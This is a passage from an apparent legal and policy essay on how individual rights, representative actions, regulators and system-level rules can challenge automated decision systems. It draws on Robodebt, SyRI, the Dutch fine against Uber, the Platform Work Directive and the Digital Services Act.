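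A court sets a binding precedent when other courts must follow its decision on a question of law. OQ went to court over her own credit record, and the CJEU's ruling in her case now applies to credit scores throughout the EU. One persistent challenger is enough to lead to a precedent, so a right that few people use could still change a system. If 150 people challenge a credit agency and each has an independent 1% chance of reaching a binding judgment, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%.

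The agency can lower those odds. The American legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that organisations that repeatedly face the same kind of dispute can settle the cases that might make bad law for them and fight the ones they expect to win. Most individuals want their money more than a precedent, so they accept the settlement. If settlements cut each challenger's chance of a binding judgment to 0.1%, the chance that anyone gets one falls to about 14%, even if the agency is paying more people than before.

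In a representative action, an organisation brings a case on behalf of many affected people. It may seek money for each of them or ask a court to stop the practice. Pooling claims helps with Smuha's "threshold problem", because a loss of $1,000 seldom justifies hiring a lawyer, while 5,000 such losses come to $5 million. An organisation that wants the system changed is also less likely to drop the case in return for one person's refund. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue on their behalf, and leaves each country to decide whether such bodies may act without anyone's authorisation.

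Regulators can treat a batch of complaints as evidence about a practice. They can inspect internal records that no complainant could get, then fine the deployer or order it to change the practice, regardless of how many people complained. But they choose which complaints to pursue, and they may take years.

In pooled access, each person asks for their own data, and a union or research group combines the answers to look for a pattern that one person's data would not show. This provides evidence but no remedy by itself. Any pattern they find can then support a lawsuit, a complaint to a regulator or a negotiation over pay.

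### Winning appeals while Robodebt went on

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it equally across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and honestly claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The department responsible then asked her to prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old, and claimed a debt if she could not. Before the scheme, staff had usually looked into such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers.

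People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. He decided several more cases the same way that year. The department obeyed each order but kept averaging everyone else's income.

The rulings had no force beyond the people who had appealed. A federal tribunal in Australia belongs to the executive branch. It considers one official decision afresh and replaces it where necessary. Its reasons may persuade officials and other tribunal members but do not bind them. These first-level welfare rulings were also private, so the next person with a Robodebt letter could not look them up. A higher level of the tribunal generally published its decisions, and beyond it was the Federal Court, whose ruling would have bound the department. But people who have won have nothing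 to appeal, so only the department could take Carney's rulings further, and it did not. In its 2023 report, the royal commission into the scheme criticised how the department had dealt with such rulings.

Victoria Legal Aid, which provides free legal help in one Australian state, took the question to the Federal Court by another route. In February 2019 it sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, and the department recalculated her debt as zero, leaving the court little to decide. This is the tactic Galanter described. Legal Aid then sued on behalf of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay an alleged debt. The department reduced her debt to almost nothing too, but her lawyers kept the case going with a small claim for interest.

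In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major litigation, concluded that averaging alone could not support a debt. In November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. A week later it conceded Amato's case, and the court declared the demand against her invalid.

Even then, the parties agreed on the orders, so no judge had to write a full judgment on the argument, and the scheme did not end through precedent in the usual way. The government gave in because it expected to lose. It also faced a class action, which could apply the same argument to hundreds of thousands of people.

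When the Federal Court approved a settlement of the class action in 2021, it estimated that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. It had already promised refunds and cancelled the outstanding debts, and the settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the royal commission had revealed more about what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

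Carney's first ruling came about 32 months before the scheme stopped. The early wins did some good, because Carney went on to publish the legal argument and lawyers later made much the same case in court. But the department could lose any number of these cases and keep the scheme running, as long as each one concerned a single debt.

### A case that needed no victim

In the Netherlands, campaigners challenged a fraud-detection system as a whole instead of bringing individual cases. A 2014 law let public bodies link their records on matters such as tax, benefits, housing and debts, and search them for signs of fraud. The software, System Risk Indication (SyRI), produced risk reports on people for officials to investigate, and the authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The state kept the risk model secret and did not tell people that SyRI had flagged them. A right to contest one's own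 risk report would therefore have been almost useless, because of what Smuha calls the "knowledge gap problem".

In 2018 a coalition that included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, sued the state over SyRI, and the country's largest union federation joined the case. Dutch law lets an organisation go to court for the interests it exists to protect, so the coalition did not need to find someone SyRI had wrongly accused. The coalition relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

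The district court in The Hague ruled for the coalition on 5 February 2020. It accepted that the state had good reason to look for fraud and could use new technology to find it. But it held that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and private life, largely because nobody outside the government could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated against people in poor areas. The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

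Organisations used the right to private life, which belongs to individuals, to stop the whole SyRI system. This counts against the claim that structural aims are lost when they are written as individual rights. Article 22 of the GDPR, the right written for automated decisions, contributed much less. The court did not decide whether SyRI's reports counted as such decisions, because it could strike down the law without doing so.

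The SyRI case depended heavily on the Dutch rule about who may sue, which does not require an injured person. *Urgenda*, Smuha's counter-example on climate policy, was another Dutch case that relied on this rule, so the two cases are weaker evidence about places where courts require an injured person. SyRI was also easy to give up, because the Dutch press had reported in 2019 that its projects had found little or no fraud. And the court's objection to secrecy left room for a successor. In 2024 the Dutch parliament gave final approval to a law, which opponents call "Super SyRI", that lets public bodies share and analyse data in partnerships.

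### How 171 drivers led to a fine of €825 million

Uber's French drivers used the third channel, a regulator. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and it permanently closed some accounts when ratings stayed low. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, brought a collective complaint for more than 170 of the drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection regulator. Because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, EU rules made the Dutch regulator responsible for the investigation. It began in April 2021, after CNIL had passed on the complaint, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

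The Dutch regulator dealt with the drivers' complaints one at a time. In December 2023 it fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly, and in July 2024 it fined the company another €290 million for sending their data outside the EU. It ruled on the automated suspensions last, on 17 August 2026 according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), and announced the decision four days later.

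The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case involving 171 drivers and incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) by the European Data Protection Board, the body in which Europe's data protection regulators cooperate. The regulator found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. Drivers lost their income from Uber for as long as their accounts were closed. The fine is the second largest ever under the GDPR, as Gore-Langton notes in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026).

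Uber has appealed, so a court could still reduce or cancel the fine. The company called it disproportionate. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it also objected that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Uber says people now review account suspensions and drivers can appeal them.

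The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped, which makes it hard to credit the fine with stopping them. The complaint may have helped, because drivers filed it two years before the end of the period the regulator examined. But other drivers were suing Uber in Amsterdam over similar practices during those years, and the outside evidence does not separate the effect of the complaint from that of the lawsuits.

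The fine may do more to change what other companies expect. It comes to about €4.8 million per complainant, far more than a driver could claim for a few weeks of lost fares. Regulators can impose fines this large because the GDPR's upper limit depends on a company's worldwide turnover. A deployer that could safely ignore 171 separate claims therefore has reason to take one collective complaint seriously, and it can avoid another fine only by changing how it treats every driver.

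The drivers get none of the fine, because GDPR fines go to the state. A driver who wants compensation has to claim it separately. The drivers also waited about six years for a decision on suspensions, some of which dated from 2018. The EU has since tried to shorten such cases. Agence Europe's *EU Council formalises streamlining of GDPR rules for data transfers between countries* (2025) reports the approval of rules meant to speed up complaints that involve regulators in more than one country.

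### Turning access requests into evidence

The French drivers could describe what had happened to them, but drivers challenging how a platform sets pay or assigns work first have to find out how it does so. In the Amsterdam litigation, six Uber drivers used their right of access to request their personal data and information on how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings, as Turki describes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026). Other drivers brought a similar case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company.

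A British drivers' union supported the cases, and an organisation called Worker Info Exchange planned to pool the data. The companies argued that the drivers were abusing the right because they really wanted the data for a union's purposes. The district court rejected that argument in 2021. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further in the drivers' favour and ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems.

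Pooling works best when the question does not require everybody's records. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford analysed data that 258 British Uber drivers had obtained, covering about 1.5 million trips. They found that Uber kept a larger share of fares after it introduced a new pricing algorithm. Any driver could notice a low fare, but only many drivers' records from before and after the change could show a general pattern. Drivers who share their data may differ from those who don't, so the average for all drivers is uncertain, but this matters less when comparing the same drivers' share of fares over time.

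Access requests are particularly useful where courts do not make opponents hand over documents before a trial. The German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung gives the example of an employee who claims pay for unpaid hours and asks for the employer's digital shift records. In its report on ten EU countries, experts found that authorities do too little to enforce workers' data rights, but the foundation counts access requests among the few areas where enforcement has worked.

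### Requests for other purposes

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus could restrict this use of the right. At present, a person's motive hardly matters. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient who suspected bad treatment could get a free first copy of their dental records even if they wanted it to sue the dentist. The Commission wants to let organisations refuse a request, or charge for it, when somebody abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data", as quoted by the legal commentary publisher Mondaq.

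The Commission presents the whole package as simplification. It wants to make the EU more competitive while keeping existing protections, according to a note from the Council of the EU, and it estimates savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though that figure covers many changes besides this one. For access requests, the proposal's explanatory text gives examples of abuse, such as a person who asks for data hoping that the company will refuse and owe compensation, or who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Companies can fairly complain about such requests, which take up staff time without protecting anyone's data.

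Drivers who want to know how an algorithm sets their pay do not resemble those examples, so the effect on them largely depends on how far the wording reaches beyond the examples. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, interprets the change as allowing employers to refuse, delay or charge for a request that is not exclusively about data protection, but Mondaq's commentary calls the practical effect speculative. Organisations would still have to show that a request was manifestly unfounded or excessive, although under the explanatory text they would need to prove this only to a "reasonable level".

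The wording better supports the cautious reading, because a company could refuse a request made for a purpose outside data protection only if the request was also abusive. But EDRi's concern does not depend on companies winning the argument in court. Suppose that 300 drivers ask for their data and a platform calls all the requests abusive. If only one driver in ten contests the refusal, the union gets at most 30 records, and gets them late. A weak ground for refusal can therefore do more damage to an effort to pool data than to a single determined claimant.

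The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, so Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec examined the effects on workers for the European Trade Union Institute, a research centre linked to Europe's unions. In their 2026 study, they considered how four past cases in which workers had won a claim or a regulator had acted, including the Uber and Ola cases, might have gone under the proposed rules. Turki reports that they concluded workers would probably have had to make more specific requests, fight refusals or pay for legal help to get information the employer already held. They also think the Omnibus's proposed change to Article 22 would have given Uber a stronger defence in the deactivation case.

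This method is good for finding where a case could fail. In Amsterdam, for example, the companies objected to the drivers' union purpose, and the new wording would strengthen that objection. But all four cases succeeded under the present law, so a stricter rule could only make their outcomes look worse. The study cannot show how often companies would use the new ground or how many abusive requests it would stop.

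The law has not changed yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the Parliament expected to settle its position in February. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung has urged the negotiators to reject the proposed limit on access requests.

### Forty-three disputes

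*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, published in June 2026) makes a wider comparison of 43 disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of a company or public body about AI. Robodebt, SyRI and the Uber fine are not among them. The researchers found candidate cases in a database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and the news. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half.

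Organisations often kept remedies for individuals separate from changes to the system. In 2016, for example, Arkansas began using software to decide how many hours of home care disabled and older people should get, and nearly half of them had their hours cut sharply. When people sued, officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted an audit or any change to the algorithm. The state replaced the software only after a federal court found a due process violation and a state lawsuit invalidated it.

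Disputes tended to achieve more when people could trace a tangible harm to a particular person, when they had visible allies, when the organisation had an affordable alternative, when an authority could enforce a result, and when campaigners tied individual incidents to a wider pattern. Pi and colleagues argue that strength in one of these five factors does not make up for weakness in another. For instance, a large coalition achieves little if no authority can enforce its demands. European regulators have fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI several times, but it has no office or assets in the EU and has largely avoided paying.

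Pi and colleagues also found that different factors matter at different stages. In Idaho, people with disabilities sued in 2012 over a formula that set their care budgets. The state called the formula a trade secret, so their lawyers argued that the secrecy left them no fair chance to contest the cuts. That due process argument worked, and in a 2017 settlement the state promised to replace the formula. The state still had not finished replacing it when Pi and colleagues wrote, and in March 2025 a court held the responsible department in contempt and appointed an official to supervise it. By that stage the plaintiffs no longer had to prove harm, but they needed someone to enforce the settlement.

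The Idaho case also shows how people can use an individual right to challenge a whole system. The plaintiffs' right to a fair procedure gave them standing in court, and the remedy was a new formula for everyone. Teachers in Houston made a similar argument against secret software that scored their performance, and the school district stopped using it.

The table of outcomes records the abandonment of a system in 16 of the 43 cases, and compensation or restitution for individuals in only seven. These counts are weak evidence against the idea that people win individual remedies but leave the system unchanged. One of the two academic collections was about decisions to discontinue algorithms, so abandoned systems were likely to be common in the sample, and the 16 include Idaho, where the replacement is unfinished. Some changes did come without any individual win. For example, the chatbot company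 Character.AI restricted minors' access before courts had resolved the lawsuits over harm to teenagers.

### What took the system's place

Abandoning one system does not necessarily return decisions to people. Arkansas defended its software as more objective than human assessors, and when the courts ruled against the state, it brought in a different assessment tool. Idaho promised a better formula. These changes may have been very valuable to people who depended on the care, but they addressed the complaint that the software was unfair and secret. Someone who objected to an algorithm setting care hours at all would have seen little change.

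In other cases people did regain a role in decisions. When British students protested in August 2020 against an algorithm that had lowered many of their A-level grades, the government withdrew it within days and used teachers' assessments instead. Australia's welfare department could no longer base a debt on averaged income alone, so someone had to gather other evidence. Uber now says it uses human reviewers.

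The difference seems to come from what the challengers could attack. The Uber complaint concerned the absence of a human, so the natural way to comply was to hire reviewers. The plaintiffs in Arkansas and Idaho attacked bad or hidden calculations, which were most naturally fixed by calculating better. British schools could return to human judgement quickly because they already had their teachers' estimates. An office that has dismissed most of its caseworkers does not have that option. This suggests that the longer a deployer has relied on software, the less likely these cases will be to restore human decisions.

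### Why some cases added up

Robodebt allows a nearly controlled comparison between tribunal appeals and Federal Court cases. Both challenged the same calculation with much the same argument, but only the court cases helped to end its use. The table lists them with the other challenges.

| Challenge | Same rule for everyone? | Could the deciding body act on the whole system? | Who wanted more than an individual remedy? | Result |
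|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt tribunal appeals | Yes | No | Few appellants had organised support | Scheme continued |
| Robodebt court cases | Yes | Yes | Legal Aid and class action lawyers | Scheme ended |
| SyRI lawsuit | Yes | Yes | Rights groups and a union federation | System ended |
| French complaint against Uber | Largely | Yes | A human rights association | Record Dutch fine, under appeal |
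| Medicare Advantage appeals | Often not, because medical facts differ | No | Patients and doctors mostly sought one treatment | High success rate continued |

One person's case seems unlikely to change a whole system unless the system applies the same rule to everyone. If a court decides that averaging cannot prove Amato's debt, it has in effect settled the point for hundreds of thousands of people whose debts were calculated the same way. By contrast, appeals over nursing care each depend on the patient's condition, so an insurer can lose most of them without anyone ruling on how it makes decisions. Challenges to newer AI could face the same problem, because a model that weighs hundreds of facts differently for each person has no single rule for a court to strike down. Challengers can still attack features that apply to everyone, such as secrecy or the lack of a human reviewer.

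The challengers also needed a body with power over the system, and someone willing to continue after the first offer of a refund. The two usually occurred together, since reaching such a body takes money and patience, so the cases cannot show which mattered more. Legal Aid's experience with Masterton suggests that access to a court is not enough alone, because the department could end the dispute by cancelling her debt. Preventing that required a second plaintiff and a claim for interest.

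Cost affected how quickly deployers gave in. The Dutch state lost little by giving up SyRI. Australia had counted on large savings from Robodebt and kept it running for more than two years after Carney's first ruling. Public attention presumably helped in all these cases, but it cannot explain the difference alone, because the press had heavily criticized Robodebt since early 2017.

All of this relies on a few famous disputes, and people hear much more about challenges that succeed than about those that fail. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their public sources favour high-profile cases. Carney's private rulings became widely known largely because the scheme later collapsed. If officials had lost similar appeals over a scheme that survived, there might be no royal commission to uncover the rulings, and each person who won would know only about their own case.

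Some successes are also hard to see, because a company that rewrites its software after three awkward complaints, or keeps its reviewers because of the Uber fine, has no reason to announce it. Researchers could find some cases of both kinds by taking every complaint a regulator received in a given year, including those it closed without action, and checking several years later whether the practice complained about had changed.

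## Which structural harms give nobody a claim, and what can law do about them?

The campaign against Robodebt needed someone with a miscalculated debt, and the complaint against Uber needed drivers who had lost their accounts. Individual rights are harder to apply to an office whose software makes no mistakes and whose applicants don't object to it.

### An office that always gets it right

A hypothetical benefits agency decides 60,000 claims a year, a job that once took 60 caseworkers. Software now decides every claim lawfully. Applicants get clear, accurate reasons, and all of them freely chose the software over a caseworker. The agency does not replace caseworkers who retire, and ten years later it has four employees who review files on request. They are allowed to change a result, but they have never decided a claim without the software and would not know when to overrule it.

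Article 22 of the GDPR does not stop any of this, because it allows solely automated decisions with explicit consent. If an applicant asks for human review, one of the four employees checks the file and confirms the result. A skilled caseworker would have confirmed it too, so the applicant cannot show that the reviewer's lack of skill made any difference.

An explanation does not reveal the problem either. The letter accurately gives the facts and rules behind one claim, but there is no reason for it to include how many people in the building could have decided that claim themselves. The applicant has no grounds to contest the decision, because there is no better one. A court would find no error to correct and no loss to compensate. A representative action would not help, because none of the 60,000 claims it combined would be worth anything.

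The loss appears only when something changes, for example if Parliament rewrites the benefit, the supplier goes bankrupt or triples its price, or a minister orders a quiet, unlawful tightening of the rules. Sixty caseworkers could apply a new law by hand, notice absurd results, or resign in protest, as the social workers in Kungsbacka did, but four reviewers could do little of this.

One applicant might eventually get a claim, because the GDPR lets people withdraw their consent at any time. She could withdraw hers in the eleventh year and ask for a person to decide her case, and the agency might then have nobody competent to do it. But she could enforce this right only after the agency had lost the skill, and the agency could satisfy her by briefly hiring one retired caseworker.

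The agency may not have harmed anyone. Offices often give up skills, and few people regret that pension clerks no longer do long division. If the software were certain to stay correct through every change in the law, caseworkers would add nothing to accuracy, and the case for keeping them would depend on responsibility and leverage. But the example assumes that every decision is correct. A real agency would have to check, and after ten years its staff could no longer do so using their own judgement.

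A real agency would probably not rely on consent, because data protection law rarely regards consent to a public authority as freely given. It would need a law authorising automation, which would leave applicants in much the same position, except that the legislature would have agreed on their behalf.

### What one person's consent does to others

Consent settles matters between the person who gives it and the organisation that receives it, but Viljoen (2021) argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that it cannot settle the effects on everyone else. Technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, and can then apply what they learn to people who never supplied data.

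Viljoen's main example is software that recognises gang tattoos. In one version, a company trains it on photographs of prisoners, including a man called Adam, who had no say. The police then use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. If Adam had a right to refuse, it would probably protect Ben too, because Adam would use it. In the other version, Adam has left his gang and regrets joining. He posts pictures of his tattoos on a site for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the site and trains its software on the pictures. Adam has consented and got what he wanted, but the police still detain Ben.

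Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical, and the relation between Adam and Ben horizontal. Data protection law mostly deals with vertical relations. Stronger rights for Adam would do nothing for Ben in the second version, and Ben would be no better off if the picture had come from somebody else. This can affect many people. About 270,000 people downloaded the app that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used to gather Facebook data, and the consultancy obtained the profiles of about 87 million people, roughly 320 for each person who downloaded it.

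Ben's case is still easier than that of the perfect benefits agency, because he is an identifiable person whom the police have detained, and he may have a claim against them. The argument about consent also applies to the agency, although Viljoen is mainly concerned with inequality between groups, not with officials losing control. Each of the agency's 60 caseworkers used to handle 1,000 claims a year. If 95% of applicants agree to automation, the other 3,000 claims need only three caseworkers. The applicants who wanted a person to handle their claims did not agree to an office of three, but nobody can blame any single applicant who accepted automation, because each one's consent removed only about a thousandth of a job.

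Viljoen proposes giving more of these decisions to democratic institutions. Public statistical agencies and libraries, for example, already manage information for the public under strict limits, and groups of workers have begun to collect their own data for negotiations with employers. Pooling the rights of people who supply data is not enough, because it leaves out people like Ben. Viljoen would keep some individual rights, including protection against being identified from data meant to show general trends.

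Under such institutions, residents would have a say in whether the agency automated. A democratic procedure would address the complaint that nobody asked the public, but it would not guarantee that any caseworkers remain, because residents might vote to automate.

### Small effects from lawful systems

*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by the Swedish National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), examines harms that build up without anyone breaking the law. It covers AI systems that rank, recommend or generate what people see. Over time, these systems can affect what information people receive, how they judge it and what they then do. The Board argues that a million recommendations that all push people towards the same behaviour might cause harm, even though a single one hurts nobody.

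A 2012 study covered 61 million Facebook users, some of whom saw a message on the day of an American election encouraging them to vote. The researchers estimated that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes, or one for every 180 users. None of these voters could know that they voted because of the message, and most people would consider it harmless or even good. But a company that showed such a message only in chosen districts could tip a close election without giving any voter an obvious ground for complaint.

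Kommerskollegium finds that the division of work among EU authorities leaves such effects out. Market surveillance bodies look for dangerous products and platform regulators supervise services, while societal risks "have no single regulatory owner". It compares this with chemicals law, which began with rules on particular substances and later had to deal with people's repeated exposure to many at once.

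In an interview about the analysis, Kommerskollegium's trade policy adviser Heidi Lund calls for better use of existing laws instead of new ones, with stronger enforcement and better access to data. Her proposal is modest for a gap described in the analysis as structural, but there are reasons for caution. According to the analysis, researchers have little evidence linking these effects to measurable changes in trade, and China can act against lawful but socially harmful influence at scale, but does so through a state that controls what people see. A regulator with broad power over lawful influence could itself threaten democratic control.

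The analysis concerns users and markets, so its proposals would do little about the benefits agency. A regulator following them might notice software that steers millions of shoppers, but would have no reason to count the agency's caseworkers.

### Borrowing from environmental law

Pollution can damage a river without making any particular resident ill, and environmental law has long provided ways to act before anyone falls ill. Smuha proposes adapting three of them for AI: public oversight, public monitoring and procedural rights that do not require proof of individual harm.

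Under public oversight, a deployer would have to assess a system's effects on democracy and the rule of law, as well as human rights, before designing or buying it. A public body would also publish the assessment and let anyone with an interest comment. If the deployer went ahead, the system would have to meet set standards and be evaluated regularly, and it could be independently audited. The process would start when a deployer planned to introduce a system, so nobody would have to be refused a benefit first. In the imagined agency, residents could ask at the start who would still be able to decide a claim in ten years.

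Smuha models continuous public monitoring on the European Environment Agency, which collects and publishes independent information on the state of the environment. A similar agency for AI would track how its widespread use affects institutions over time. Smuha concedes that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but points out that existing indexes already break it into parts. To measure human control, the agency could count the officials able to decide a case without software, or test how long an office could keep working with the system switched off.

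The procedural rights come from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on the environment. It lets people request environmental information without giving a reason, comment on plans, and go to court when an authority ignores these rights or breaks environmental law. With similar rights over AI, Vinge could have asked Trelleborg directly for information about its program. A resident who had never applied for aid could have sued if the city had skipped an assessment.

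That resident's remedy would depend on what the law requires. The US Supreme Court held in 1989, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, that the main American law on environmental assessments prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. Under a similar AI law, an agency that lost in court could write the missing assessment, state in it that the agency would soon have no caseworkers, and continue as planned.

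Campaigners have achieved more where the law sets a limit that an authority can break. EU law capped average annual nitrogen dioxide concentrations in the air at 40 micrograms per cubic metre, and Britain exceeded the cap in many areas. The environmental law group ClientEarth sued, and in 2015 the UK Supreme Court ordered the government to prepare new plans. In 2016 and 2018 the High Court found that the replacement plans were still unlawful. ClientEarth did not have to show that the air had made any particular person ill. There is no comparable minimum for the number of officials who must be able to decide claims themselves.

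The EU has adopted parts of Smuha's programme. Smuha criticised the 2021 proposal for the AI Act because it gave people no right to complain to a regulator and treated each system in isolation, without considering the cumulative effect of many. The final act added the right to complain. It also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed the chapter that contains this duty. The assessment must describe the arrangements for human oversight and the risks to people the system is likely to affect, but it need not consider whether the institution could still manage without the system.

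### When an association can sue and its members cannot

A climate case has loosened the requirement that a person or group bringing a claim be a victim. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four women and an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their government was doing too little about climate change. Heatwaves are particularly dangerous for older people.

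The court rejected the four women's own complaints. To count as victims, they had to show that climate change exposed them to intense harm and that they had a pressing need for individual protection. But the court let the association proceed without requiring that any of the people it represented could meet this test, and the association won. The court's press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024), reports that the judges found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life and, unanimously, that it had violated the right of access to a court.

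*Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* (Sefkow-Werner, 2025) describes the criteria for the association as mostly formal, in contrast to the high threshold for individuals. For instance, an association must be lawfully established, and its purposes must include protecting affected people. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* welcomes the opening for associations but notes that the judgment effectively shuts out individuals and that its wider impact was still unclear more than a year later.

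The Dutch court in the SyRI case could hear the campaigners because a national rule allowed them to sue. KlimaSeniorinnen suggests that the European Convention on Human Rights can sometimes support a similar case in countries without such a rule. But the European Court of Human Rights tied its approach to the special features of climate change, and it still does not let just anyone sue in the public interest. An association must also represent people whose lives, health or well-being climate change threatens, and the applicants to the perfect benefits agency face no such threat. The judgment therefore helps with who may sue, but an association for these applicants would still have to find a human right that the agency had violated.

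Winning did not give the association control over the result either. The court left Switzerland to choose its own measures, and within months both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

### Giving workers a say before the software changes

The EU's Platform Work Directive combines individual rights with a role for workers' representatives. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone who works through an app, and that the company must consult workers' representatives before it changes its systems. A driver can therefore contest the closure of her account, and her representatives can object to a new way of rating drivers before anyone loses work because of it.

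The directive requires companies to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and these staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems' decisions. It also protects them from dismissal or other punishment for using that authority. At least every two years, companies must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, and the workers' representatives must take part. These provisions come closer to solving the problem of the four reviewers than a right to human review does, because they require an organisation, even when nobody complains, to keep skilled staff who have the authority to override decisions.

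The consultation duties don't cover self-employed couriers. But if a platform controls a person's work, the directive presumes that the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli cite the European Commission's estimate that one in five platform workers has the wrong status. A courier who gains employee status under this rule also gains representatives whom the company must consult.

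In Germany, food delivery platforms can weaken the arrangement by hiring riders through subcontractors. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support requiring platforms to employ these riders directly, an idea also raised by the Bundesrat, which represents the German states. Otherwise, one company may run the algorithm while another employs the rider.

Most EU countries have not yet put any of this into national law. All but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The four that met it were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). On the eve of the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Unions warn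 that some governments that missed the deadline plan to weaken existing labour laws.

The delay matters because a directive generally gives nobody enforceable rights against a private company until national law implements it. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late countries, as it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistleblowers. On deadline day the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). There is almost no evidence yet of how the combination works in practice.

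The directive also applies to an unusual kind of employer. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms managed people with software from the beginning, so they had few human dispatchers to lose. It doesn't cover public offices, where caseworkers still have skills and authority to protect. Newsom vetoed the nearest equivalent for public employees, California's AB 2656.

### Appeals and risk assessments on large platforms

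The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since 2024, combines the two forms differently. Anyone whose post or account an online platform restricts can usually complain to the company, which must not decide the complaint by software alone. The user can then go to an independent dispute body. Separately, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their services' "systemic risks" every year, including risks to elections and public debate, and act to reduce them. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

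According to the Commission, dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This helps the people who won, but platforms report billions of moderation decisions a year. An appeal also concerns one post or account, so it cannot address how a recommendation system affects public debate.

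More than 20 services have had to carry out the yearly assessments, and they published the first reports in late 2024. The clearest success came from a related duty to assess risks before introducing an important new feature. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that paid users in points for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not first assessed whether the scheme could be addictive, particularly for children, so no user had to prove an addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August, 105 days after the case began, promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

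That case was easier for the Commission than most will be, because the feature was new and separate from the main app, and the assessment was missing. Challenging a bad assessment of an established system is harder. Kommerskollegium argues that the act does not specify systemic risks well enough to enforce, and sets no threshold at which the gradual erosion of public debate would require action. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges and transparency failures, not for a poor risk assessment.

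### Do the two forms need each other?

Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, argues that individual rights and regulation of whole systems each do something the other cannot. People want rules on algorithmic decisions to protect dignity and autonomy, to ensure that the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate, and to prevent problems such as error and bias. Kaminski thinks only individual rights can fully address the concerns about dignity and legitimacy, while error and bias also call for regulation of the system. That regulation involves cooperation between public authorities and private companies, and Kaminski expects it to fail unless the public and affected groups can hold the participants to account. Where they cannot, individual rights can help make the regulation legitimate.

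The forms can help each other. The imagined lender's refused applicants, for example, needed both their letters and the lender's records to make a case against its rule. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* treats the impact assessments that the regulation already requires as a link between individual rights and the governance of whole systems. A deployer that has studied how its system affects different groups is better able to explain a decision to one person.

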